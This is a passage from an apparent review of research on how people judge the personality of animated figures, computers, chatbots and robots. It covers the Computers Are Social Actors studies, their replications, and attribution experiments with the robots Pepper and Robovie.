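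Fifty-nine people each watched one clip, with either wide or narrow gestures. Many earlier researchers had shown everyone both versions, but a viewer who has just seen wide gestures may call narrow ones introverted only by comparison. Participants first described the figure's personality in their own words and then filled in a standard questionnaire on the Big Five traits. The figure with wide gestures scored 3.61 for extraversion on a five-point scale, and the one with narrow gestures scored 2.64 (d = 1.08). With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen viewer of the wide gestures would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen viewer of the narrow ones about 78% of the time.

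The movements clearly mattered, though the second figure's score was close to 3, the neutral point. People seem to have found this figure more unremarkable than introverted. When they described it in their own words, they most often called it agreeable.

To compare these free descriptions with the questionnaire, two coders matched each one to a list of 339 trait adjectives. Both took "arrogant" as a sign of low agreeableness, but one read "has leadership qualities" as dominant and the other as cooperative. They placed only 57 of the 102 descriptions under the same broad trait. This measures how well the coders agreed about the words, and the viewers may have agreed more or less about the figure. The coders agreed on 32 descriptions of the wide gestures, and 17 of these referred to extraversion. The overall difference between the two figures fell just short of statistical significance (p =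 0.054).

Liu and colleagues suspected that asking about a trait can create the judgement, as it may have done with the triangles. Their second experiment, with 84 participants, gives some support to this. One figure moved smoothly, and another moved in a tense, jerky way meant to suggest emotional instability. Participants rated the jerky figure as less stable on the questionnaire (d = 0.72), but few mentioned stability when describing the figures in their own words. They more often called the jerky figure disagreeable and the smooth one extraverted.

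Viewers' judgements of an animated figure's personality can only be checked against what the designer intended, because the figure has no behaviour outside its clips. Their judgements matched that intention fairly well for extraversion but poorly for emotional stability. This is an odd standard, though, because if everyone who sees a jerky figure finds it unfriendly, then the figure does look unfriendly, even if the designer intended something else.

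Even movements as small as those of the eyes can also affect the character people see. Luo (2022), in *Studies on Individuality of Interactive Robots*, gave one lifelike android the eye movements of two different people with similar personalities. Observers rated it as if it were two robots with similar but distinguishable characters. Luo warns that scales made for people may not suit machines that look less human. For example, if a robot vacuum cleaner cleaned a room in many original ways, its owner would probably never notice, because people do not look for originality in a vacuum cleaner.

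### Electric shocks for a virtual woman

Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, asked people to hurt a virtual character, whereas viewers of the triangles and the gesturing figures only had to watch. In an immersive virtual environment, participants read out words for her to remember. Whenever she made a mistake, they had to press a button that supposedly gave her an electric shock, and the voltage rose each time. She complained and eventually demanded to stop. All the participants knew that neither she nor the shocks were real.

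Of the 34 participants, 23 could see and hear her throughout. The other 11 met her at the start, but then a curtain came down and she communicated only by text. According to *Virtual Reality for Research in Social Neuroscience*, everyone in the text group gave all the shocks, while six of the 23 who could see and hear her withdrew early. With groups this small, a difference of that size would arise by chance about 15% of the time, so the withdrawals are weak evidence on their own. But Slater and colleagues also found that the people who could see and hear her tended to react as if the situation were real, both in the feelings they reported and in bodily signs of stress.

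In *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues, 2018), 40 people went through a similar simulation. When they read out the possible answers, they stressed the correct word more than a control group of 20 people who had not been through it. They were apparently trying to help the virtual learner avoid the simulated shocks.

Like the readers of the assigned Castro essays, the participants in virtual reality knew a fact that should have changed their response, but it had less effect than one might expect. However, they were reacting to apparent pain, which is a passing state, and could feel terrible about pressing the button without having any opinion of what the woman was like. Their distress is also poor evidence about what they believed, since people cry at films without forgetting that the dying man is an actor.

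### Does it matter whether a person is in control?

Participants in Slater's experiment knew that the woman was software. In an online game or a virtual meeting, the same figure might be an avatar controlled by a person. Jim Blascovich and colleagues proposed in 2002 that believing a person is in control affects some responses to a virtual character but not others. In their threshold model, a character influences people once it seems social enough, either because they believe a person controls it or because it behaves very realistically. If they think it is software, it has to behave more realistically to have the same influence.

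The threshold depends on the type of response. Automatic reactions, such as flinching when a figure comes too close, require little of either factor, so they should be the same whether a person or software controls the figure. Deliberate responses, such as forming an opinion of the character or deciding how to treat it, require more, so believing that a person is in control should make a difference.

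Astrid von der Pütten and colleagues argued in 2010 that people's responses to a virtual character depend much more on how it behaves than on whether they think a person controls it. In their experiment, people talked to a virtual listener that they believed was either a person's avatar or a program. This belief made little difference to how they judged the listener or behaved towards it, but they responded more strongly when it nodded and reacted to what they said. The argument is close to the claim that people apply social rules even to ordinary computers.

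Fox, Ahn and colleagues (2015), in *Avatars Versus Agents*, combined the available studies and found that virtual characters had more influence when participants thought a person, rather than software, controlled them. This result appears to support Blascovich's threshold model but does not test it properly. The model makes different predictions for different kinds of response, and Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, object that the analysis pooled opinions, feelings, task performance and physiological measures into one number. The pooled result also cannot show whether the belief affects trait judgements.

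Two later meta-analyses analysed the outcomes separately. Felnhofer, Knaust, Weiss and three colleagues covered 20 studies of immersive virtual reality with 911 participants. Zhou and colleagues covered a wider range of studies, 146 in all, in which people dealt with either a human or a chatbot, robot or virtual character that did the task equally well. The table gives some of the differences as Hedges' g, which is almost the same as d. Positive numbers mean a stronger or more favourable response to the human, or to the character that people believed a human controlled.

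| Outcome | Source | Gap | What kind of response it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense that someone is there | Felnhofer and colleagues | 0.65 | Felt presence |
| Evaluation of the character | Felnhofer and colleagues | 0.30 | Partly a trait judgement |
| Likeability | Zhou and colleagues | 0.35 | Partly a trait judgement |
| Competence | Zhou and colleagues | 0.46 | Trait judgement |
| Capacity to act intentionally | Zhou and colleagues | 0.71 | Judgement about its mind |
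| Sharing and helping | Zhou and colleagues | 0.65 | Treatment of the partner |
| Relying on the partner under risk | Zhou and colleagues | 0.02 (not significant) | Influence |
| Taking advice, matching movements, keeping distance | Zhou and colleagues | 0.00 (not significant) | Influence |

Felnhofer and colleagues also found no difference in behaviour, and interpreted their results much as Blascovich would, with belief affecting deliberate responses but not automatic ones. The wider set of studies fits this account less well. Relying on a partner when money is at stake is a deliberate choice, yet people relied on machines about as much as on humans. They did share less with machines, but that can be explained without a threshold model, because a program has no use for the money.

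The gaps of 0.35 and 0.46 in trait judgements may have little to do with believing that a person is in control. People may instead have rated robots lower because they looked like robots. In many of these studies the machine looked different from the human, and in those the gap in the human's favour was 0.54 for likeability and 0.61 for competence. Where the two looked the same, the gaps were 0.06 and 0.17, and neither was statistically significant.

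This comparison has its own weakness, because studies were not randomly assigned to match appearances. Machines with a physical body had a larger disadvantage in competence (0.67) than virtual ones (0.23), and making a robot look like a person is harder than using the same animated figure twice, so differences in appearance, body and setting are hard to separate. Only 11 studies measured likeability with matched appearances, and their confidence interval allows a human advantage of up to 0.27. That is close to the 0.30 that Felnhofer and colleagues found for evaluations in virtual reality, though the p-value of 0.024 for that estimate implies a plausible range of about 0.04 to 0.56. Both analyses are compatible with a small effect of belief on how favourably people judge a character, but the matched studies are not compatible with a large one.

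The evidence therefore supports von der Pütten's view more strongly for judgements of character than for the feeling that someone is there. But likeability and competence are broad, favourable qualities. Viewers could find a character equally likeable whoever they thought was controlling it, and still judge its shyness differently depending on who that was. Liu's experiments show that movement can create impressions of more specific traits, but they did not vary who viewers thought was in control.

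When a person controls a virtual character, it is also harder to know whose traits the behaviour expresses. Nowak and Fox (2018), in *Avatars and Computer-Mediated Communication*, point out that there is no sharp line between human and software control, since a player may press one key and the computer then plays a whole sequence of movements. For example, the sequence might be a big, sweeping wave whose width and speed were chosen by an animator. Every player who presses that key produces the same wave, but someone who meets the avatar may still think the player is outgoing, even though the player chose only to say hello.

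## Do people treat ordinary computers as social actors?

A computer that only displays text has no body, and its users usually know that nobody is typing the replies, whereas viewers of an animated figure can see it gesture and may suspect that a person is controlling it. In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University began testing whether people apply social rules even to text-only computers. They concluded that people do, and called this claim Computers Are Social Actors (CASA). *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) extended the claim to television and other media.

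### Crossing out "person" and writing "computer"

In Reeves and Nass's method, the researcher starts with an established social science rule about how people treat one another, for example that people like those who praise them, even when the praise is undeserved. She replaces the person giving the praise with a computer and predicts that people will like a computer that praises them. She then repeats the original experiment with a computer in place of the human tutor who praised the students. If the result matches the original, she concludes that the rule applies to computers too.

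By 1996 Reeves and Nass could draw on 35 studies. Their method gives definite predictions, and it doesn't depend on asking users whether they think of computers as people, which most would deny. But it usually lacks a human group for comparison, and the researchers chose which rules to test, so we can't tell from their successes how many other rules failed to carry over to computers.

### Are people polite to a computer?

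People give kinder answers when someone asks about herself than when a third party asks about her. Reeves and Nass illustrate this with Ed Koch, a mayor of New York who liked to ask voters, "How am I doing?" Most people would tell him he was doing well, but they might be more critical if a newspaper pollster called that evening and asked the same question.

Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber reported a computer version of this situation in 1994. Heyselaar (2023) repeated it from the original scripts and describes the procedure in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. A computer showed each participant 20 facts about American life, such as how many teenagers kiss on a first date. After each fact, participants indicated how much they already knew about it. They believed that their answers determined which facts came next, but everyone saw the same facts in the same order.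 The researchers wanted participants to feel that they were interacting with the computer and not just reading from it.

The computer then gave a multiple-choice test of 12 questions, told every participant that eight answers were right, and displayed praise for its own tutoring. Finally, participants rated the session on adjectives such as "competent", "fair" and "friendly". One group did this on the computer that had taught them, and another on an identical computer in a different room. To avoid obvious human touches, the researchers gave the computer no voice or face and never used the word "I" in its text.

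Participants who stayed at the same computer gave an average rating of 5.6, compared with 4.5 among those who moved to the other one. Their ratings also varied less, as one would expect if some of them were holding back criticism. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999), a fuller report, includes a third group who answered on paper and were also less favourable than those who stayed at the same computer. A second experiment, in which the computer spoke, produced the same pattern. Each experiment had only 30 participants, ten in each group.

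Reeves and Nass report that the participants used computers daily, and that all of them said confidently that they would never change an answer to be polite to a computer. Reeves and Nass took this as a sign that the politeness was unconscious. But the participants had each filled in only one questionnaire, so they could not have known whether they would have been harsher in the other room. Their denials make deliberate politeness unlikely, but cannot show that politeness of any kind caused the gap.

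### A personality made of a few lines of text

The politeness experiment measured how people treat a computer. Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995), in *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, came closer to trait inference by varying how the computer behaved. They gave 48 people the Desert Survival Problem, a standard exercise in which the survivor of a plane crash ranks salvaged items, such as a torch and a mirror, by usefulness. Each participant discussed the items with either a "dominant" or a "submissive" computer. The dominant computer used assertions and commands, expressed high confidence and always went first. The submissive one used questions and suggestions, expressed low confidence and always went second. Both gave the same information, in replies the researchers had written in advance.

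Participants recognised the difference between the two computers. Converted to *d*, the gap in their ratings was large, at about 1.2 for dominance and 1.4 for submissiveness. They did not rate either computer significantly warmer or more competent than the other, so they had not just formed a better overall impression of one. They filled in the questionnaires on paper, which should have removed any wish to please the machine.

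Nass and colleagues had chosen participants who scored as dominant or submissive on a personality test. Psychologists had often found that people like others who resemble them, and these participants responded to computers in the same way. They rated a computer with a style like their own as more competent (*d* of about 1) and somewhat warmer (about 0.6), and they were more satisfied with their own performance. *How Real Are Computer Personalities?* (Moon and Nass, 1996) reports a later experiment with 88 users in which the computer's style changed partway through. Users responded especially well when it became more like their own, much as people tend to warm to someone who gradually comes to like them.

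The dominance ratings could be descriptions of the text only. A participant who reads "Put it higher" and calls the computer dominant may mean only that it has just given her an order, just as a viewer may call a triangle a bully to sum up a film. Nobody asked her whether the computer would be equally bossy about something else. The preference for a similar computer seems to be stronger evidence that people attributed a personality to it, because the same text drew different reactions from different readers. But someone who likes plain orders might also prefer a bluntly worded instruction manual, without thinking that the manual has a character.

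In 1997, Nass, Youngme Moon and Nancy Green tested whether people apply gender stereotypes to computers with male and female voices. People thought a computer with a male voice was the better teacher of a technical subject, and one with a female voice the better teacher of love and relationships. They based these judgements of ability on the gender the voice suggested, not on anything the computer had done, so the study is little help in explaining how people infer traits from behaviour.

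In another 1997 experiment, B. J. Fogg and Nass had a computer praise people for their work on a shared task. They told some participants that the praise was sincere, and others that it had nothing to do with how well they had done. The second group responded about as positively as the first, both in how they felt and what they thought of the computer. As with the assigned Castro essays, people knew that a statement was uninformative and it still influenced them. But praise can be pleasant even if it is empty, so the result doesn't show that users thought the computer had a good opinion of them.

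### Old brains and overlearned habits

Nass and Moon (2000) attributed all these results to what they called mindlessness. Children practise rules such as "be polite" and "return a favour" so often that following them eventually takes no thought. A computer that uses words, takes turns and does a job people normally do, such as teaching, provides enough cues to trigger the habit. The user then follows the rule without asking whether it makes sense for a computer. Nass and Moon describe a similar lapse with television sets, in which people rated the content more highly when the set was labelled as a specialist in one kind of programme than when it was labelled as a generalist.

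On this view, users do not have to believe that the computer has feelings. Nass and Moon rejected anthropomorphism as an explanation because the users in their experiments denied believing this. Reeves and Nass rejected the idea that users were being polite to the programmer, partly because participants who used two computers assumed that the same person had programmed both.

Reeves and Nass also offered an evolutionary explanation. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved like a person was a person, so human brains had no reason to develop a way of telling people from things that only behave like them. They describe how the puppeteer Shari Lewis took her puppet Lamb Chop to a US congressional hearing. After the puppet commented on television violence, a senator asked Lewis whether she agreed with Lamb Chop, and apparently nobody laughed at first.

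From this, Reeves and Nass concluded that "all people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media", including children, students, business people and experts in technology. They thought people could stop themselves, much as a frightened viewer can tell herself that it's only a film, but that this took effort and was hard to keep up when they were tired or busy. Gilbert and his colleagues had found that busy observers similarly fail to correct their judgements of people. If Reeves and Nass are right, giving users a second task should make them treat a computer more like a person. The politeness experiments did not test this.

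Their theory also implies that the passing of a few decades should make little difference, because brains do not evolve that fast.

### The same experiment thirty years later

Heyselaar tested this in 2022 with 132 participants, mostly students, at Radboud University in the Netherlands. She used an ordinary desktop computer, the original script and the same facts about American life. She left out the paper questionnaire because people may answer differently on paper for reasons unrelated to politeness.

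| | Participants | Rating on the same computer | Rating on a different computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (1994) | 20 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Replication (2022) | 132 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

The difference had disappeared, and so had the smaller variation in ratings given on the same computer. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about −0.4 to 0.3 standard deviations. Participants may therefore have been slightly more polite to the computer that taught them, but much less so than the original experiment suggested.

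Heyselaar thinks the novelty has worn off. The Stanford participants used computers every day, but mainly for e-mail and word processing, and a machine that taught them and commented on their answers would have been unusual. She compares this with later technology. Robot tutors at first helped children learn more than ordinary teaching did, but the advantage shrank after three weeks. In another study, people who talked to a chatbot over three weeks found it less likeable and believable each time.

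The ratings do not fit this explanation very well. If novelty had made people enthusiastic about the computer, participants in 1994 should have given higher ratings than those in 2022, but they didn't. Enthusiasm would also have raised the ratings in both rooms, so it cannot explain why people were kinder in one of them. To explain that difference, novelty would have to make people treat the computer as somebody whose feelings matter, not just like it, and the studies of robot tutors and chatbots do not test whether it does.

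Heyselaar also sorts earlier studies by whether the technology was new at the time. Studies found social effects with a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot in 2016, but not with a text-based chatbot in 2003 or robots in 2021. But few people had talked to a chatbot in 2003, so it is odd to count the chatbot as familiar. Researchers who decide what was novel after seeing the results can make almost any pattern fit.

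The original effect may also have been exaggerated. With ten people in each group, a difference is statistically significant only if it is at least 0.94 standard deviations. If the true effect were 0.3, such an experiment would detect it about one time in ten, and the estimate would then be at least three times too large. The original result was a *d* of about 1.6, with a confidence interval from roughly 0.6 to 2.6. That range does not overlap with Heyselaar's, so chance in a single sample is unlikely to explain the difference by itself. Chance is a more plausible explanation if researchers ran other small experiments and published only the ones that worked. The Stanford group did find the effect more than once, but always with small samples.

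Heyselaar also suggests that participants may have been polite in the second room too because they thought their answers would get back to the first computer, since people now assume that computers share information through the internet. A user today might also think she is rating the program or website rather than the machine. She might then be just as polite when she opens the same program on a computer in another room.

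The second room's ratings rose to the polite level of the ratings given on the same computer. If people had stopped being polite, we would expect the same-computer ratings to have fallen towards the second room's earlier, franker level. The rise fits the idea that people were polite in both rooms, but the comparison is between American students in the 1990s and Dutch students in 2022, who may have enjoyed the quiz more. A better test would be to tell half the participants that the second computer is not connected to anything. If those participants were more critical than the rest, Heyselaar's result would no longer count against CASA.

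Until someone does this, the cause of the change remains unknown. But the politeness experiment no longer supports the claim that all people automatically treat desktop computers as social actors.

### Favours, smart speakers and labels

Other rules have had mixed results too. Fogg found in 1997 that people did more favours for a computer that had helped them. Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012), in *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*, tried to repeat this with the Desert Survival Problem. A helpful computer appeared to search a database for 22 seconds, gave useful advice and awarded the participant 47 points out of 50. An unhelpful one appeared to search for two seconds, offered trivia such as the early sales history of the torch, and awarded 13. The computer then asked participants to rank sets of colours by brightness for as long as they were willing, supposedly to improve its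 colour perception.

The 54 participants did not do significantly more favours for the helpful computer. Agreeable people even did fewer favours for it than disagreeable people, the opposite of what one would expect if they were treating it as a person. However, the number of favours varied enormously between participants, and Gerritsen and colleagues had excluded seven people who did the most, so only a large effect was likely to show up.

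Smart speakers, such as Amazon's Echo, have given more positive results. *Voice Assistants are Social Actors* (Schneider, 2022) reports four experiments with 407 participants in total. People rated the speaker more favourably when it asked for the rating itself than when they gave the rating on a separate computer. They were more helpful towards a speaker on their own team and returned favours to a speaker that had helped them. They also applied gender stereotypes to the speaker, and its voice affected how readily they went along with its answers. Similarly, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) found that people teamed with a desktop computer saw it as friendlier and more like themselves, and were more open to its influence.

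The politeness result has a weakness that the original experiment avoided. Participants presumably spoke their ratings to the speaker and entered them on the computer, and people may be kinder aloud than on a screen for reasons other than concern for the device's feelings. Schneider's other experiments do not depend on this comparison, but the one on favours had only 66 participants, and its effect varied with their personalities, which fits poorly with a theory about all people.

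The evidence that people are polite to robots is weaker. In 2020 Benedikt Leichtmann and Verena Nitsch adapted the politeness experiment to a robot and found less robust effects than earlier studies of computers had suggested. Most research has nevertheless moved towards robots and smart speakers. *The role of politeness in human–machine interactions* (Ribino, 2023) reviewed 113 papers on politeness between people and machines, of which 38% dealt with robots and 21% with smart speakers.

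A stricter test of CASA keeps the machine's behaviour the same and changes only what people believe about it. If social habits respond to cues without any thought, that belief should make little difference. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) told participants that their interviewer was either a human or a computer. Those who thought it was human made more of the expressions and gestures people use to engage or appease someone. Recent chatbot studies have had similar results. In *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, Dolan (2025) describes an experiment in which people revealed more about themselves to a chatbot, and found it more supportive, if they believed it was a person. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) reports that replies written by a language model created more closeness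 than replies written by people, but only when participants thought a human had written them.

These experiments are evidence against the strong form of the claim, that people respond to a machine just as they would to a human because they do not stop to think about the difference. They do not show that people treat a machine as a mere tool, since someone can open up a little to a chatbot and more to a person.

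Familiarity also seems to matter. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites evidence that people become less polite over the course of a conversation with an AI system, and do so faster than with another person. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* repeated a 2019 study of customer-service chatbots that wrote in a conversational, human style. This style still gave users a stronger sense of dealing with somebody, but its effects were generally smaller than in the original study. This decline fits Heyselaar's account, although repeat studies often find smaller effects even when the real effect has not changed.

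Researchers have responded by narrowing the theory. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) accepts the theory's core assumption but allows that desktop computers may be an exception. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) goes further and asks "which configurations of a computer make it a social actor again". *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that the classic experiments usually involved a single session with a machine that followed fixed rules, whereas a modern chatbot may adapt to its user and remember earlier conversations.

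*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* describes another revision of the theory, in which people follow scripts they have learned from dealing with media as well as from dealing with people. Someone who has used voice assistants for ten years may have learned to give them short commands without a "please", and may do this as thoughtlessly as she thanks a shop assistant. This would explain why behaviour towards computers can change within a generation while human brains stay the same. It also makes the theory harder to test, because almost any behaviour could count as following some script unless researchers say in advance which one people have learned.

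### Judging a computer and being polite to it

Being polite to a computer is different from inferring its traits. Participants in the politeness experiment rated the session with words such as "friendly", but the computer had behaved identically in both groups. The groups differed in how candid they were, not in what they had concluded from the computer's behaviour. People could stop being polite to a computer and still think it was bossy.

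Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation* (2003), measured both kinds of response in one experiment. They had 130 students discuss the Desert Survival Problem by text with a partner. Half believed the partner was a computer program and half believed it was another student in the next room, but everyone received scripted replies from a computer. Some students had an assertive partner, which told them, for example, that the torch "needs to be rated higher". Others had an unassertive partner, which asked whether it should maybe go higher. Unlike most CASA experiments, this one therefore compared a machine with an apparent human that behaved the same way.

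The students rated the assertive partner 6.6 for assertiveness and the unassertive one 4.0, a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations. (The scale was probably longer than the seven points Shechtman and Horowitz mention, because ratings averaging 6.6 out of 7 cannot vary as much as they report.) The gap was similar whether students thought they were talking to a program or a person. They also considered the two equally expert.

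However, students behaved very differently depending on what they believed about their partner. Those who thought they were talking to a human wrote about 35 words per comment, compared with 28 for those who thought it was a program. Those who believed their partner was human also made about four times as many remarks that had to do with the relationship, such as compliments, personal disclosures and attempts to assert themselves (11.9 on average, against 2.8). Two coders who read the conversations without being told what each student believed guessed that belief correctly 79% of the time.

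The students judged the program's manner much as they judged a person's, but put far less effort into getting on with it. This is the best support in this line of research for the claim that trait judgements transfer to computers, and it does not depend on people being polite to them. It is also consistent with the small differences Zhou and colleagues found between judgements of a human's and a machine's likeability and competence when the two looked the same.

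Both this experiment and the one by Nass and colleagues used a style that was easy to recognise from the wording, so calling a partner assertive after a dozen blunt messages took little inference, whoever sent them. Neither experiment tested whether users expected the computer to be as assertive in a different task, or how they would have rated it if they had learned that someone had ordered the programmer to write commands. Similar ratings might therefore mean that people attributed a lasting trait to both partners, or only that they agreed about the tone of the messages.

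## Do people judge a robot's character by behaviour it was programmed to show?

A robot's designers decide in advance whether it will flatter people, insult them or argue for a cause. People who know this have a reason not to judge the robot by that behaviour, much as readers of the assigned Castro essays had a reason not to judge a writer by the essay. Shechtman and Horowitz gave their students no such reason, because they never explained why the partner wrote so bluntly. In several experiments with robots, researchers told people who or what was behind the behaviour, and then measured whether this changed their judgement of the robot.

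### The same speech from a person and a robot

Edwards and Edwards came closest to repeating the Castro experiment with a robot, in *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?* They recruited 267 American adults online and analysed the answers of 231. Each participant watched a one-minute speech about legalising medical marijuana. The speaker was either a graduate research assistant or Pepper, a humanoid robot, and the two spoke at the same speed with similarly lively gestures. The speeches for and against legalisation differed only in a few words, such as "should" and "should not".

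Participants read that the speaker had written the speech, and that the speaker had either chosen which side to take or received it as an assignment. After the video they rated what the speaker "truly believes", from 1 for someone who opposes legalisation to 7 for someone who supports it. About nine in ten Americans support it, so the speech against was the unpopular one. The average ratings were:

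| | Speech in favour | Speech against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person chose the side | 5.72 | 3.81 | 1.91 |
| The person had no choice | 5.31 | 4.00 | 1.31 |
| The robot chose the side | 5.91 | 2.62 | 3.29 |
| The robot had no choice | 5.63 | 2.48 | 3.15 |

Across the choice and no-choice conditions, participants rated the person's attitude 5.52 after the speech in favour and 3.89 after the speech against. They rated the robot's attitude 5.78 and 2.56, respectively. The side the speech took explained 23% of the variance in ratings of the person and 58% in ratings of the robot. Participants inferred an attitude from both speakers' words, but more strongly from the robot's, and most of the difference came from the speech against, which was the unpopular one. They were also more confident that they knew what the robot believed (4.95 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.42 for the person).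 Learning that a speaker had no choice did not make them significantly less confident.

Participants also rated the speakers on eight qualities, including likeable, intelligent and trustworthy, which Edwards and Edwards combined into an overall impression. Participants rated the robot higher when it had to speak against legalisation (4.71) than when it had chosen to (3.91). The person's ratings were 5.19 and 4.93, a difference that chance could easily produce. Participants apparently excused the robot, but not the person, for having to give an unpopular speech, even though they thought the robot opposed legalisation just as firmly whether or not it had chosen to speak against it.

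Participants made allowances for the robot, but the experiment doesn't establish that they made more for it than for the person. The assignment improved the robot's rating by 0.80 points and the person's by 0.26. The difference between these improvements is only about one standard error, so chance could explain it too.

### What one assistant and one robot can show

In the Castro experiment, taking away the writer's choice halved the gap between the two essays. Here it reduced the gap by about a third for the person and by only 4% for the robot, and neither reduction was statistically reliable. With roughly 20 to 35 participants in each group, the results for the person are compatible with either no reduction or a halving, but a halving looks unlikely for the robot.

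Some participants may have missed the information about choice. Edwards and Edwards report checking only whether people knew which side the speaker had argued, whereas Jones and Harris ran a second experiment partly because they worried that readers had overlooked the assignment. The overall impressions of the robot suggest that at least some viewers noticed the information, but they may not have believed that Pepper could choose a position on marijuana. Anyone who assumed that a programmer had picked the side in both cases would have had no reason to judge the two robots differently.

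The ratings of the person are more puzzling, because participants placed somebody who had freely chosen to argue against legalisation at 3.81, almost exactly in the middle of the scale. Jones and Harris's readers put the writer of a freely chosen essay against Castro close to the extreme. For assigned speeches, ratings of the two sides differed by a *d* of about 0.9 for the person and 2.3 for the robot, compared with 1.82 for the assigned essays in Many Labs 2. The topics and materials differ, so this comparison is loose, but it suggests that the robot stood out partly because participants inferred unusually little about this particular person.

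One possible reason is that the research assistant supported legalisation, as most Americans do, so the speech against it sounded half-hearted and viewers noticed. A robot's delivery is less likely to reveal a private opinion. Viewers may also have expected an American adult, but not a robot, to support legalisation. However, this second explanation also predicts that the person would seem more supportive than the robot after the speech in favour, which did not happen. Researchers would need to test several people and several robots to find out whether the difference is between people and robots in general or only between this assistant and Pepper.

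Edwards and Edwards also excluded participants who opposed legalisation, to ensure that every viewer would disagree with the speech against it. The harsher judgement of the robot might therefore be a response to an unusual opinion or to one the viewer didn't share. Including opponents of legalisation would have helped to separate these explanations, because they would have disagreed with the popular speech.

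### An insult somebody else wrote

In *The Fundamental Attribution Error in Human-Robot Interaction* (Horstmann and Krämer, 2022), Pepper commented on the participants themselves, which is less detached than having them watch a robot argue about marijuana. The 394 participants took part online and believed they were talking to Pepper live, but the researchers had recorded its half of the conversation. After a short film about soil, Pepper asked ten questions that were meant to be hard, such as how big grains of sand are, and commented on the participant's performance after every second answer. Regardless of their answers, it told half of the participants that they were doing very well, and the other half things like "I am impressed by how bad you are at this!"

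Beforehand, some participants had read that Pepper would decide freely what to say. The others had read that a programmer had specified the comments and that Pepper had no choice. Afterwards they rated Pepper on scales from 1 to 5:

| | Pepper's own comments | Programmer's comments | Insults | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (control over what it does) | 2.43 | 1.90 | 2.14 | 2.20 |
| Responsibility for the comments | 1.97 | 1.48 | 1.72 | 1.74 |
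| Competence | 3.07 | 2.88 | 2.80 | 3.16 |
| Sociability | 3.10 | 3.05 | 2.27 | 3.88 |
| Appeal as a friend | 2.48 | 2.35 | 2.30 | 2.54 |

The source of the comments affected how participants judged Pepper's agency and responsibility. It also slightly affected one measure of competence, but a second measure showed no difference. Ratings of sociability depended on whether the comments were pleasant, and an insult lowered these ratings just as much when a programmer had written it.

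Horstmann and Krämer also report an indirect effect. People who thought the comments were Pepper's own saw more agency in it, and people who saw more agency found it more sociable. But participants rated agency and sociability in the same session, so those who liked Pepper may have been more inclined to see agency in it.

Horstmann and Krämer think the main result points to the fundamental attribution error. If a programmer wrote the insults, participants had a strong reason not to blame Pepper for them, but they ignored it when they rated the robot's character.

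But on the sociability scale, participants rated qualities such as whether Pepper was cold or warm, rude or kind. A robot that tells someone how bad she is at a quiz is rude to her even if a person scripted its words, just as a letter can be rude even if a secretary drafted it. Participants may have been describing the conversation, which would not be a mistake.

Two other results fit this reading. First, the difference between praise and insults was about 2.5 standard deviations for Pepper's sociability but only 0.25 for its appeal as a friend, though many people may not want a robot as a friend however polite it is. Second, participants put most of the responsibility on the programmers, even when they had read that Pepper decided for itself what to say. Someone who blames the programmers and still calls Pepper rude has not overlooked the programming.

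She may even be right to expect more rudeness, because a robot with a fixed script will insult the next person who takes the quiz, just as the passenger's chatbot will be curt tomorrow if the company doesn't change its instructions. Horstmann and Krämer would have had to ask how Pepper would behave in a different task, or with a different script, to show that participants had made an error. They also didn't include a human tutor reading out another person's comments for comparison, so their results can't show whether people excuse robots less readily than they excuse one another.

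### Who designed the rock garden?

A person can operate a robot by remote control instead of programming it in advance. *Adults’ Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness* (Gary, 2014) used a humanoid robot, Robovie, to study how people divide credit for a piece of work. Eighty adults watched the same four-minute video, in which Robovie helped a man design a Zen rock garden by encouraging him and showing him pictures. They also saw a photograph of a hidden room where an experimenter had sat. Half read that the experimenter had only supervised the recording while Robovie spoke, moved and made eye contact by itself. The other half read that the experimenter had controlled Robovie's speech, movement and eye contact.

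On a scale from 0 to 6, participants gave Robovie 2.95 for agency, which here meant capacities such as remembering, thinking and planning, when they believed it acted by itself. They gave it 1.38 when they believed the experimenter controlled it (*d* = 1.08). Matt received about 5.1 in both cases. Gary also asked whose names should appear if the design won an award:

| | Robovie acted by itself | The experimenter controlled it |
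|---|---|---|
| Matt | 87.5% | 97.5% |
| Robovie | 52.5% | 22.5% |
| The hidden experimenter | 2.5% | 52.5% |
| Robovie's designer or programmer | 62.5% | 22.5% |

These participants discounted the robot's contribution, much as Kelley's theory predicts. Because they knew that a person was choosing Robovie's words, they gave that person much of the credit. Only the description differed between the two groups, which supports the general point in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) that people's responses depend on how a system is presented as well as on what is inside it.

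Horstmann and Krämer's participants made no such allowance for Pepper's rudeness, but they were answering different questions. Credit for an act depends on who is behind it, so the hidden experimenter matters a great deal, whereas a comment is rude or kind whoever wrote it. A remote operator is also a more obvious candidate for credit than a programmer, because the operator decides what to do while Matt is working. When someone operates Robovie remotely, it resembles an avatar, and praise for an idea would belong to the operator.

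Programming did not eliminate the robot's own credit in the same way. Participants who believed that Robovie acted by itself seem to have seen no contradiction in crediting both the robot and its designer or programmer for coming up with ideas. They gave the robot 3.05 out of 6 and the designer or programmer 3.98.

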